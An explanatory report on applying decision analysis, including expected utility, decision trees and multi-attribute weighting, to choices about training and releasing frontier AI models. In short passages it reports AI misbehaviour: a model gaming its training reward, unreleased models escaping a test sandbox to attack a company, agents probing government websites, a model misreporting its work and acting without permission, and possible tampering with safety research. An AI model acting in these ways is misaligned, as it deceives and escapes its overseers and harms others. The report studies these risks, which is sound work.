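# How to Build a Decision Model for Training or Releasing a Frontier AI Model

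## What a decision model contains and what it is for

A decision model is an explicit statement of the available options, the outcomes each might lead to, how probable those outcomes are, and how good or bad they would be. The options can then be ranked by calculation. Oil companies, hospitals and governments have used such models since the 1960s for choices such as where to drill or whether to operate. This report's decision model is for choosing what a developer or government should do with a single frontier AI model.

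*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Its examples in mid-2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which would qualify now because newer models are more capable.

To train such a model, a developer starts with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer runs the network on a very large body of text and other data, changing the weights slightly after each batch to improve the network's predictions. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model.

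Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, or it can publish the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can run or alter the model, and nobody can take it back. Staff often use a model inside the company well before its release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders know much less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release.

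Koessler and her co-authors treat starting a large training run and releasing a model as "go/no-go decisions", and point out that a company making one necessarily accepts some level of risk. In their example, a company that releases a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its help. The company accepts that risk even if nobody writes down the reasoning, but writing it down lets other people see which probability or value judgement the decision depends on, and challenge it.

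### The parts and the rule

An option is a complete course of action, such as "offer the model to vetted customers for three months, then to everyone unless testers find a way round the safeguards". "Release the model" is too vague to count as an option because it leaves open what happens next.

Uncertain events are things the decision-maker does not control, such as whether someone uses the model to build a weapon, whether the safeguards hold, or whether a rival publishes something similar next month. An option and an event together lead to an outcome. The analyst describes each outcome by its attributes, which are the measured aspects the decision-maker cares about, such as deaths or lasting loss of human control. The analyst then places the outcomes on a single scale of value.

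The last part is a rule for choosing. The standard one is to maximise expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here a is an option and s runs over a list of possible events, exactly one of which will happen. P(s | a) is the probability of s if the decision-maker picks a. U(a, s) is the utility of the resulting outcome, a number that measures how good that outcome is. The formula multiplies each utility by its probability and adds up the results, and the rule is to pick the option with the highest total.

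The usual argument for judging options by their average outcome, rather than their worst or most likely one, rests on a theorem from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, must not reverse the preference between them (independence). And no outcome may be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain (continuity). Economists have mostly criticised independence. Continuity seems reasonable when the stakes are money, but less so when one of the outcomes is the end of human control. Some decision rules don't use probabilities, for cases where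 nobody can defend a number.

A decision tree is a diagram of the same calculation, with a branch for each option and smaller branches for the events that may follow. In an example with invented numbers, a developer can release a model or hold it back, and a catastrophe would kill one million people. If no catastrophe occurs, releasing the model saves 150 lives over the next year through better medical advice, but release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in that year. Holding it back saves nobody and still leaves a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe, because other developers' models stay in use.

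| Option | Event | Probability | Lives | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No catastrophe | 0.9999 | +150 | +150 |
| Release | Catastrophe | 0.0001 | −1,000,000 | −100 |
| Hold back | No catastrophe | 0.99998 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold back | Catastrophe | 0.00002 | −1,000,000 | −20 |

Release scores about +50 lives and holding back −20, so release is better by 70. Modest changes to the inputs reverse this. If the chance of catastrophe under release is 1 in 5,000, release falls to about −50 and holding back is better. Holding back is also better if the probabilities stay the same but the decision-maker gives a death in a catastrophe twice the weight of a death elsewhere, perhaps because a disaster on that scale also breaks the society around it. Release then scores −50 and holding back −40. The first change concerns facts and the second concerns values, so two people who disagree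 about release can use the tree to find out which kind of disagreement they have.

### Accepting options, with their risks attached

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argues that acceptable-risk problems are choices between alternatives, so no single all-purpose number can express the acceptable risk for a society. Strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks, and each option brings some risk along with its costs and benefits. By this argument, whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is acceptable can't be answered without the alternatives, which the tree sets out. *Acceptable risk* (1981), by Fischhoff and the same four co-authors, develops the argument at book length.

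The invented tree shows what they meant. With only two options, full release was worth its 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. A third option is staged access, which means releasing the model to successively wider groups and deciding at each step whether to continue or stop. If staged access saves 140 lives and carries a 1 in 25,000 chance of catastrophe, it scores about +100, twice as much as full release. The 1 in 10,000 risk is then no longer worth taking, even though the risks and benefits of full release haven't changed.

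This gives a good deal of power to whoever lists the options and consequences. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that how a problem is defined, including which options and consequences the analysis considers, is the controlling factor in many of these decisions. They also thought the search for an objective, value-free method was doomed, and called the choice of method a political decision. That applies to decision models too. They still argued for separating questions of fact from questions of value, because doing so greatly clarifies the debate even though a clean separation is often impossible.

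Safety regulators in some industries publish numerical risk limits. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues want AI companies and regulators to develop similar limits, partly because a company that fixes a limit in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it faces. This is a serious argument against deciding case by case, because a developer that wants to release a model can usually find a larger benefit to put in the decision tree.

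But setting the limit requires comparing alternatives. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets it must weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safety measures should count, and decide how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Where a risk falls between the two British nuclear figures, operators must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, and judging that requires considering what the next reduction would cost. So a threshold is better understood as the result of earlier comparisons between options. It will work well where the new options resemble the earlier ones, as they do from one airliner to the next. Frontier AI has few earlier comparisons to draw on, and Koessler and colleagues recommend that thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

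### The decision to seed hurricanes

The United States government once faced a choice about seeding hurricanes that shared some features with this one, and three decision analysts published a study of it. Project Stormfury, which began in 1962, tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft. The seeding was meant to stimulate new convection outside the eyewall, the ring of cloud around a hurricane's centre where the winds are strongest. According to NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, the theory was that the new clouds would compete with the eyewall, the eyewall would re-form farther out, and the strongest winds would drop, much as a spinning skater slows down with arms outstretched. In August 1969, crews seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days, and its peak winds fell by 31% and 15%.

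"The Decision to Seed Hurricanes", by Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North (*Science*, 1972), examined whether the government should keep its ban on seeding hurricanes that threatened the coast. The options were to seed such a storm or leave it alone, and the uncertain event was the change in its peak wind in the hours before landfall. For unseeded storms, the three researchers could estimate this change from past behaviour. For seeded storms, they considered three hypotheses and assigned each a probability after the seeding of Hurricane Debbie: that seeding on average weakens hurricanes (49%), has no effect (49%), or strengthens them (2%). Because damage rises steeply with wind speed, they started with a storm that would cause $100 million of property damage if its strength stayed constant, then scaled that figure up or down according to the change in wind.

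| Change in peak wind | Property damage | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded | Surcharge for responsibility if seeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | $335.8 million | 0.038 | 0.054 | 50% |
| +16% | $191.1 million | 0.143 | 0.206 | 30% |
| None | $100.0 million | 0.392 | 0.480 | 5% |
| −16% | $46.7 million | 0.255 | 0.206 | None |
| −34% | $16.3 million | 0.172 | 0.054 | None |

Multiplying damage by probability gives an expected loss of $116 million for the unseeded storm and about $94 million for the seeded one, including the cost of the flights. On property damage alone, seeding reduced the expected loss by nearly a fifth.

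The last column accounts for the government's responsibility for a seeded storm. By these figures, a seeded storm has an 18% chance of growing stronger before it lands, against 26% for an unseeded one. But people blame the weather when an unseeded storm grows, whereas they will blame the government when a seeded one does, and the government cannot show that the storm would have grown anyway. Howard, Matheson and North expressed this burden as extra property damage, the amount by which a natural storm would have to be worse before an official would find it as bad as a seeded storm with the same winds. These surcharges raise the expected cost of seeding to about $111 million. That is still slightly less than the expected cost of not seeding, but surcharges about a third larger would have reversed the result. The analysis also treats an official who keeps the ban in place as responsible for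 leaving people exposed to a higher chance of severe damage.

The government never seeded a hurricane to protect a coast, and the theory turned out to be wrong. According to NOAA, crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of those days. Researchers later found that unseeded hurricanes often go through the same changes, and that most hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for silver iodide to work on. If seeding has no effect on the wind, the expected cost from the table is about $139.5 million for a seeded storm with responsibility included, compared with $116 million for leaving it alone. The analysts had allowed for this possibility by giving "no effect" a 49% chance, but their ranking relied heavily on two days of good results from one storm, and the calculation could not show that those results were misleading.

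### Whose costs and benefits

The surcharge for responsibility also raises the question of whose preferences the model should represent. A family whose house is flattened loses the same house whether the government or nature caused the damage. The surcharge belongs in an account of the public good if citizens mind harm from their government's own act more than harm from nature, but only in an account of the officials' interests if it mostly reflects officials' fear of lawsuits and headlines.

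Frontier AI raises the same question on a larger scale. Koessler and colleagues separate business risks (financial, legal and reputational dangers to the company) from societal risks such as deaths, economic damage and disruption. The two can differ greatly in size. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a developer is worth $200 billion and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $20 million. If we value each life at $10 million, the expected loss from the deaths is $1 billion, fifty times as much.

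The company also mismeasures the benefits to society, and its estimate can be too high or too low. It counts revenue taken from a rival, which is no gain to society if customers merely switch between equally good products. It leaves out whatever its users gain beyond the price they pay. A company that looks only at its own accounts might therefore release a model that is too dangerous, or neglect a use that is valuable to people who cannot pay for it.

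A regulator counts more than this, but rarely everything. Its legal mandate may cover safety but not lost benefits, and it answers to one country's residents even when the harm could cross borders. It also has the same problem as the hurricane official, because the public can see the victims of a product it approved but can rarely identify the people whom a blocked product would have saved. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds for AI, which can be true even if no existing regulator counts all the harms and benefits.

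An impartial planner is an imaginary decision-maker who counts every gain and loss to anyone, anywhere. The planner is a useful standard for checking what a company or regulator has left out and roughly how much that matters. From here on, costs and benefits are those the planner counts, unless the text names someone else.

### An untested method

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the hurricane study. Ziosi and colleagues survey the techniques that risk-management standards recommend for choosing between options. These include cost-benefit analysis, which compares options by their expected gains and losses; decision trees; and multi-criteria analysis, which scores options on several weighted criteria. They report that the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI "remains largely untested" and depends heavily on context. A few developers' safety frameworks mention weighing benefits against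 risks.

They criticize cost-benefit analysis most, calling it poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, and weak on public goods and on harms that are hard to measure. Much of this is fair. Howard, Matheson and North had records of past hurricanes and a workable relation between wind and damage. Someone estimating the chance that people lose control of an AI system has no relevant history to draw on, as Ziosi and colleagues also note. But a developer that cannot measure these things must still release the model or hold it back, and its choice will imply some trade-off between the harms and the benefits even if nobody has calculated one. Ziosi and colleagues leave open which methods can support such trade-offs. They class the problem as a mismatch between frontier AI and established risk management, which suggests that applying the old techniques more diligently may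 not be enough.

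## Listing the options, from not training to open weights

An analyst can rank only the options on the list, and a frontier model's options arise at different times. By the time a developer considers publishing the weights, it has already decided to train the model, to continue when problems appeared, and to let its staff use it. An analyst who treats all of these as one "release" decision overlooks the earlier risks.

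### Where the decisions fall

Starting a training run uses money and chip time that the developer cannot get back. It also creates a file of weights that someone might steal and run without the developer's safeguards, whatever the developer's release plans. In early April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was capable enough to interest well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and took some researchers off training. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, to allow for more security on a recent model. So a developer can also choose to delay training until it can protect the weights.

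After a training run starts, the developer keeps deciding whether to continue it. It can often reverse these decisions because developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. In February 2026, Anthropic was training Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Staff noticed that the model had found ways to score well without doing the tasks as intended. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and it added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learnt these habits, and changed the tasks.

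Going back to a checkpoint doesn't undo anything the model has done to other people's computers. During reinforcement learning and testing, models run code and use tools, so they can cause harm before any customer has access. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.

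Treating internal use as risk-free in a decision model is therefore a mistake. Staff may give an internal model access to code, data and computing systems that ordinary customers can't reach. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview considers the possibility that a model could use such access to tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Switching the model off would not undo the damage, because staff might already have used the altered results to build later models and safeguards. The developer also has to decide who counts as an internal user. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a disclosure in the company's August 2026 risk report that contractors had used its models for eleven months without the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons.

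The same report described an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding, generating data and long autonomous tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that this is one of them. A model kept internal can thus still be used heavily, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

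A developer that gives a few outside partners access to a model can cut them off later but cannot take back what they have learnt. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says that more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software also got access. If a partner had leaked its findings, Anthropic could not have reversed the harm.

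General access extends this to everyone, but as long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), this in effect forced Anthropic to take them off the market. Anthropic later restored them. Customers kept whatever they had made with the models before the ban.

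Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this point in July 2025, when the company postponed an open-weight model to do more safety testing (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025).

### Finding the options in between

Arguments about frontier models often consider only whether to release a model, keep it internal, or not train it. In November 2026 Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some thought researchers could still solve the problem of controlling the most capable models. Others were not convinced and said companies should stop training new ones. Both are real options, but even with release added, they leave out most of what the same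 companies did that year. They also leave out a possibility Mills describes, in which the most capable models stay inside the companies and outsiders get access through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics.

A more systematic way to build the list is to vary five features: who gets access, to which capabilities, with which safeguards, when, and on what condition access widens or ends. Three settings for each feature give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Most will be useless, but working through them turns up options that nobody would have proposed in a meeting about whether to release.

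In 2019, OpenAI released increasingly capable versions of GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use the text generator to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the weights of the smallest version (124 million parameters) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November, leaving time between releases to look for misuse. OpenAI could not take back a version after publishing it, but publishing one size did not commit it to publishing the next. Even the largest GPT-2 was extremely weak by current standards.

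Developers now tend to hold back particular skills rather than whole model sizes. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. The Next Web (2026) reports that the general version refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, and that business customers' employees cannot use it until an administrator turns it on. OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests for defensive work.

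Anthropic goes further and sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is for general use, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for vetted security teams and life scientists, who can use it for work that Fable's safeguards would interrupt. There is no sensible yes-or-no answer to whether Anthropic should have released this model, because it released one form to the public and restricted the other.

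The release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 shows how much the condition for wider access matters. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told staff the government had asked OpenAI to start with a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the number of companies at around 20. OpenAI complied but objected to making the process "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. The company promised a public release "in the coming weeks", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and in early July it confirmed that the public would get access, about two weeks after the preview began.

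It is unclear who made that decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had needed no permission and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". An analyst has to settle who decides before drawing a decision tree. If the developer can ignore the government's wishes, immediate general access is one of its options. Otherwise, the option is to seek approval, and the government's answer is an uncertain event. A government building its own decision model would instead list requesting a delay, ordering one, and leaving the developer alone.

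### Saying what a delay is for

An option to "wait" must include what the developer will do with the time and what would end the wait. If nobody works on the problem and nothing changes outside the company, the developer will still have the same model and the same doubts, and its users will have gone without the model.

Some of the pauses of 2026 came with a plan. In August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. It used the time to strengthen its research environments against attack and to monitor more of its training. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour. In April, Anthropic staff stopped changing the company's reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month to rebuild the system behind them. They flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults and put them back only after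 repair. Teams that Anthropic moved to security work had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to their old jobs. Details like these let an analyst at least ask which risks the delay might reduce and by roughly how much.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, after its agents acted unexpectedly on US government websites. In a statement quoted in Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The statement doesn't specify any safeguard or test, so an outsider cannot tell what would end the pause. After the company held back a new model a few days later, Fazl Barez of Oxford University raised the same difficulty in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He saw real momentum for a slowdown,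 and thought the challenge now was working out what to do during a pause and how to make the most of it.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done for users, and more often pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

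News reports disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, whereas Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. Delaying and scrapping the release would be separate entries on an options list. If OpenAI fixes the model and releases it in the spring, users get the same benefits some months late. If it drops the model, they must wait for a successor, which OpenAI expects to be more capable and may therefore bring new risks.

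### Cutting the list down

A list built by varying five features will contain some impossible combinations. A developer cannot publish weights and still control who uses them, and a monitoring system on its own servers cannot monitor a copy that someone runs elsewhere. Other options are only temporarily infeasible. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, but a significant number of research jobs stayed paused because their computer systems did not yet meet the standard. The option "internal use now, with the strictest safeguards" was not yet available for those jobs.

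The analyst can also remove any option that another option dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. This requires no judgement about how much each attribute matters. The first row below is the staged-access option from the earlier invented tree, and the other two rows are invented variants of it:

| Variant of staged access | Lives saved | Chance of catastrophe |
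|---|---|---|
| Partners start at once | 140 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Partners start after three idle months | 125 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Partners start at once, under heavier monitoring | 135 | 1 in 40,000 |

Waiting idly for months saves fewer lives than starting immediately and doesn't reduce risk, so you can drop that variant. Heavier monitoring has to stay on the list because it saves five fewer lives but lowers the chance of catastrophe, and someone must decide whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. The computing power it requires may also matter. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored.

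An analyst should take two precautions before removing an option from the list. First, because the numbers are usually uncertain, another option should beat it across the whole plausible range, not just at the best guess. Second, the list of attributes must be complete. Suppose an analyst compares locking a model away with deleting it, and counts only lives saved and the chance of catastrophe. Neither option saves lives, and thieves could still steal the locked-away model, so deletion dominates. But the developer might want to use the model later, once it has better safeguards. An analyst who doesn't count this will remove a sensible option.

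### Five options for an invented model

The rest of this report uses the example of an invented developer that has just finished training a frontier model. Nobody has used the model outside the developer's own tests. The developer is choosing among five options for the coming year. As before, a catastrophe means one million deaths.

| Option | Who can use the model | Safeguards | What the developer can still undo |
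|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Nobody | Secure storage | Everything, unless someone steals the file |
| Internal only | The developer's staff | Monitoring and isolated computer systems | Further use, but not what the model has already done |
| Partners first | Trusted partners for six months, then everyone | Vetting of partners, then filters and monitoring for all users | The move to general access, and later the access itself |
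| General access now | Everyone, through the developer's servers | Filters and monitoring from the first day | Further use, but not what users have already done |
| Open weights now | Anyone who downloads the file | Only those trained into the weights, which users can remove | Nothing |

Each of the five options could be the best choice under some plausible set of inputs. An analyst at a real developer would add variants, such as publishing the weights after a year of general access or running a partner stage whose length depends on how quickly the developer learns from it. Rivals may respond differently to each option, which would change how much risk it adds.

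The table omits "do not train" because the model is already trained, and the developer has spent the money whichever option it picks. A developer still deciding whether to train would draw a larger tree, with "do not train" on one branch and these five options at the end of the other. The value of training then depends on what the developer will do with the finished model. The developer should estimate that value using the option it expects to choose under pressure from investors and competitors, rather than the one it would like to think it will choose.

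The one-year horizon affects the options unequally. After a year, a developer that has sealed its model or offered it through its own servers can review the results and choose again. If it has published the weights, people will keep using them for years, but the calculation leaves out any benefits or harms after the first year. It will understate the harms of open weights if they mostly come later, for example because people need time to learn how to remove the safeguards, and it will understate the benefits if most of them take years to arrive.

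## Choosing what to count and how to value it

To compare the five options, an analyst must decide which consequences to count and how much each is worth. Better probability estimates can't settle a dispute between someone counting deaths and someone worried about who will hold power afterwards.

*Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) gives five tests for a list of attributes. A complete list covers every consequence that could change the ranking. An operational attribute is one whose level experts can predict for each option and whose meaning the decision-maker understands. "AI safety" fails this test, while "people locked out of their bank accounts for more than a week" passes. A decomposable list lets the decision-maker judge a few attributes at a time. That is hard if, for example, nobody can judge how bad it is for one company to own all the best models without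 knowing whether courts and elections still work. A non-redundant list counts nothing twice. A list that includes both successful cyberattacks and economic damage counts many attacks twice, because attacks matter largely through the damage they do. A minimal list is as short as the other tests allow, since every attribute needs its own estimates and value judgements.

A complete list of objectives tends to start out long. Keeney and Nair (1976), in *Evaluating Potential Nuclear Power Plant Sites in the Pacific Northwest*, compared nine sites and cut about thirty candidate objectives to six attributes. They dropped an objective if its effects were small beside the others, if they were nearly the same at every site, or if serious effects were too unlikely to matter. Lost fishing revenue, for instance, was at most $500,000 a year, against yearly capital costs of $200–300 million. Crop damage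 could have reached $9 million a year, but it was so unlikely that the expected loss was only thousands of dollars.

Dropping unlikely effects requires more care with frontier AI. In the first invented decision tree, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe still added 100 expected deaths.

### What a death count leaves out

Deaths are the easiest attribute to define, and the decision trees so far have used nothing else. But an analysis that counts only deaths would rate some bad outcomes as harmless. Criminals could use a model to empty a million people's savings accounts without killing anyone. A small group could use one to take over a government, or to produce so much false evidence that people stop trusting courts and elections. People could also lose the ability to switch off AI systems, even if everyone stayed alive and well fed for years.

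Irreversibility is harder to account for because both outcomes and options can be irreversible. A harm that lasts forever is worse than the same harm lasting a month, so duration belongs in the description of the outcome. Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible option, which is a drawback because the developer can't take them back after learning of a problem. But a decision tree that follows the consequences for long enough already includes the resulting harm, so subtracting a further penalty for irreversibility would count it twice.

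Effects on later AI safety raise a similar problem. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers study and alter a strong model, which might help them make its successors safer. It might also help other people build dangerous successors sooner. Both effects matter because they change the chance of a later disaster. The invented developer's analysis stops after one year, so it needs a separate attribute for these effects. If the analyst extends the tree to cover later models, the analyst should remove this attribute, because the tree will then count the later disasters directly.

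### A scale for losing control

Lasting loss of human control has no unit of measurement. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) distinguishes natural attributes, such as deaths or dollars, from proxy attributes, which measure something related to the real concern, and constructed attributes, which the analyst builds for the problem. To compare sites for a nuclear plant, Keeney and Nair measured cost in dollars. As a proxy for radiation hazard, they counted the people living near each site, giving more weight to those who lived closer. For biological damage, two ecologists on their team wrote a scale from 0 to 8. At level 0, the plant takes a square mile of farmed or built-up land and no native habitat. Level 8 includes the complete loss of a square mile of virgin forest.

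AI developers could use many proxies, such as test scores and the number of requests their filters block, but these are poor measures of how much control people would lose. The scale below is an invented example of a constructed attribute. Its last column gives the share of the total possible loss that one decision-maker might assign to each level.

| Level | What has happened | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
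| 0 | Operators can stop or correct all their AI systems within a day | 0 |
| 1 | AI systems have acted against orders on other people's computers, and staff regain control within a month | 0.001 |
| 2 | AI systems run for over a year on computers whose owners cannot remove them, but essential services still obey people | 0.01 |
| 3 | For over five years, a large country cannot correct the AI systems running an essential service such as electricity or payments | 0.1 |
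| 4 | The government of a large country can no longer overrule AI systems, and nobody knows how to restore its control | 0.5 |
| 5 | The same is true of every government | 1 |

Without the time limits, two experts could agree about what happened and still choose different levels. The attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models would have been level 1 if staff regained control within a month. Concentration of power needs its own attribute, because this scale doesn't measure it. A president who used perfectly obedient AI systems to rule without courts or elections would score 0, because a human could still overrule the AI.

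The level numbers are only labels. The US Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985), written to help choose nuclear waste sites, uses a midpoint method to turn levels into values. An interviewer asks the decision-maker for an intermediate level such that improving from the worst level to it is worth as much as improving from it to the best. This level gets a utility halfway between those of the worst and best levels, and the interviewer repeats the question within each half. The decision-maker in the table put the midpoint at level 4.

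The values matter when outcomes are uncertain. An option that is sure to result in level 1 has the same average level as one with a 1 in 5 chance of level 5 and level 0 otherwise. But their expected losses are 0.001 and 0.2, so the second is 200 times as bad.

### Adding and multiplying

The simplest way to combine attributes is to add them:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each uᵢ is the utility of one attribute, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. Each wᵢ is that attribute's weight, and the weights sum to 1.

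This form is valid only if the decision-maker cares about the probabilities for each attribute separately and not about which levels occur together, a condition called additive independence. The Department of Energy tests for it with a pair of gambles. In an AI version, the first gamble is a coin toss that decides whether a million people die and the government collapses, or neither happens. The second is a coin toss between a million deaths with the government intact and a collapse with no deaths. Each gamble gives a 50% chance of the deaths and a 50% chance of the collapse, so the additive form rates them as equal. Many people would prefer the second because a working government can help survivors recover, so they need a different formula.

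Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives weaker conditions. Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if the trade-offs someone would make between them don't depend on the levels of the others. An attribute is utility independent if someone's choices among gambles on it alone don't depend on where the others are fixed. With two attributes, it is enough for each to be utility independent of the other. With three or more, one attribute must be utility independent of the rest, and every pair that includes it must be preferentially independent of the remaining attributes. The utility function is then either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is:

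1 + KU = (1 + Kw₁u₁)(1 + Kw₂u₂) … (1 + Kwₙuₙ)

The constant K makes U equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. With two attributes, the formula reduces to U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + Kw₁w₂u₁u₂. The weights no longer sum to 1. If they sum to more than 1, K is negative, and losing both attributes is worse than the sum of the separate losses.

Suppose the weight is 0.7 for avoiding the deaths and 0.6 for keeping the government, which makes K about −0.71. The deaths alone then reduce utility by 0.4 and the collapse alone by 0.3, but the two together reduce it by 1. Someone with these preferences would choose the second gamble.

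Keeney thinks these forms may be good approximations even when the conditions don't hold exactly. For frontier AI, adding is probably good enough for everyday harms such as fraud and bad medical advice, but it is a poor fit for catastrophes that damage several things at once.

### Weights depend on the range

A weight measures the value of moving from the worst level on a scale to the best, which is called a swing. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, British government guidance updated in May 2024, gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important to the buyers, but it should have little weight if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe. In swing weighting, a group first picks the attribute whose swing matters most and gives it 100 points. A swing that matters half as much gets 50. The group then converts the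 points into shares of the total. Modest changes in the weights can change the ranking. In an example from the guidance, raising one weight from 50% to 60% and cutting two others by five percentage points each swaps first and second place.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer can afford safeguards against dangerous medical advice or against fraud, but not both. Each fraud victim loses $10,000. For each attribute, the better option scores 1 and the worse scores 0.

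| | Medical safeguards | Fraud safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 40 | 50 |
| Fraud victims in a year | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Total if deaths get 80% of the weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Total if deaths get 5% of the weight | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The managers are choosing between medical safeguards that would prevent 10 deaths and fraud safeguards that would prevent 200,000 thefts totaling $2 billion. If they would spend $10 million to prevent a death, preventing the 10 deaths is worth $100 million, a twentieth of the value of preventing the thefts. Deaths should then get about 5% of the weight, and the fraud safeguards score higher. The medical safeguards would be the better choice only if preventing a death were worth more than $200 million. If someone asks the managers only whether deaths or fraud matter more, without giving these amounts, they will say deaths and might give deaths 80%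 of the weight, which would make the medical safeguards win easily.

A weight of 80% on deaths would have been about right on a wider scale. If the scale ran from 0 to 1,000 deaths instead of from 40 to 50, its swing would be worth $10 billion, five times the swing in fraud, and the correct weight would be 83%. The fraud safeguards would still score higher, because the two options would differ in deaths by only a hundredth of the scale. So if you ask people how important an attribute is without giving its range, no one can interpret the weight they give.

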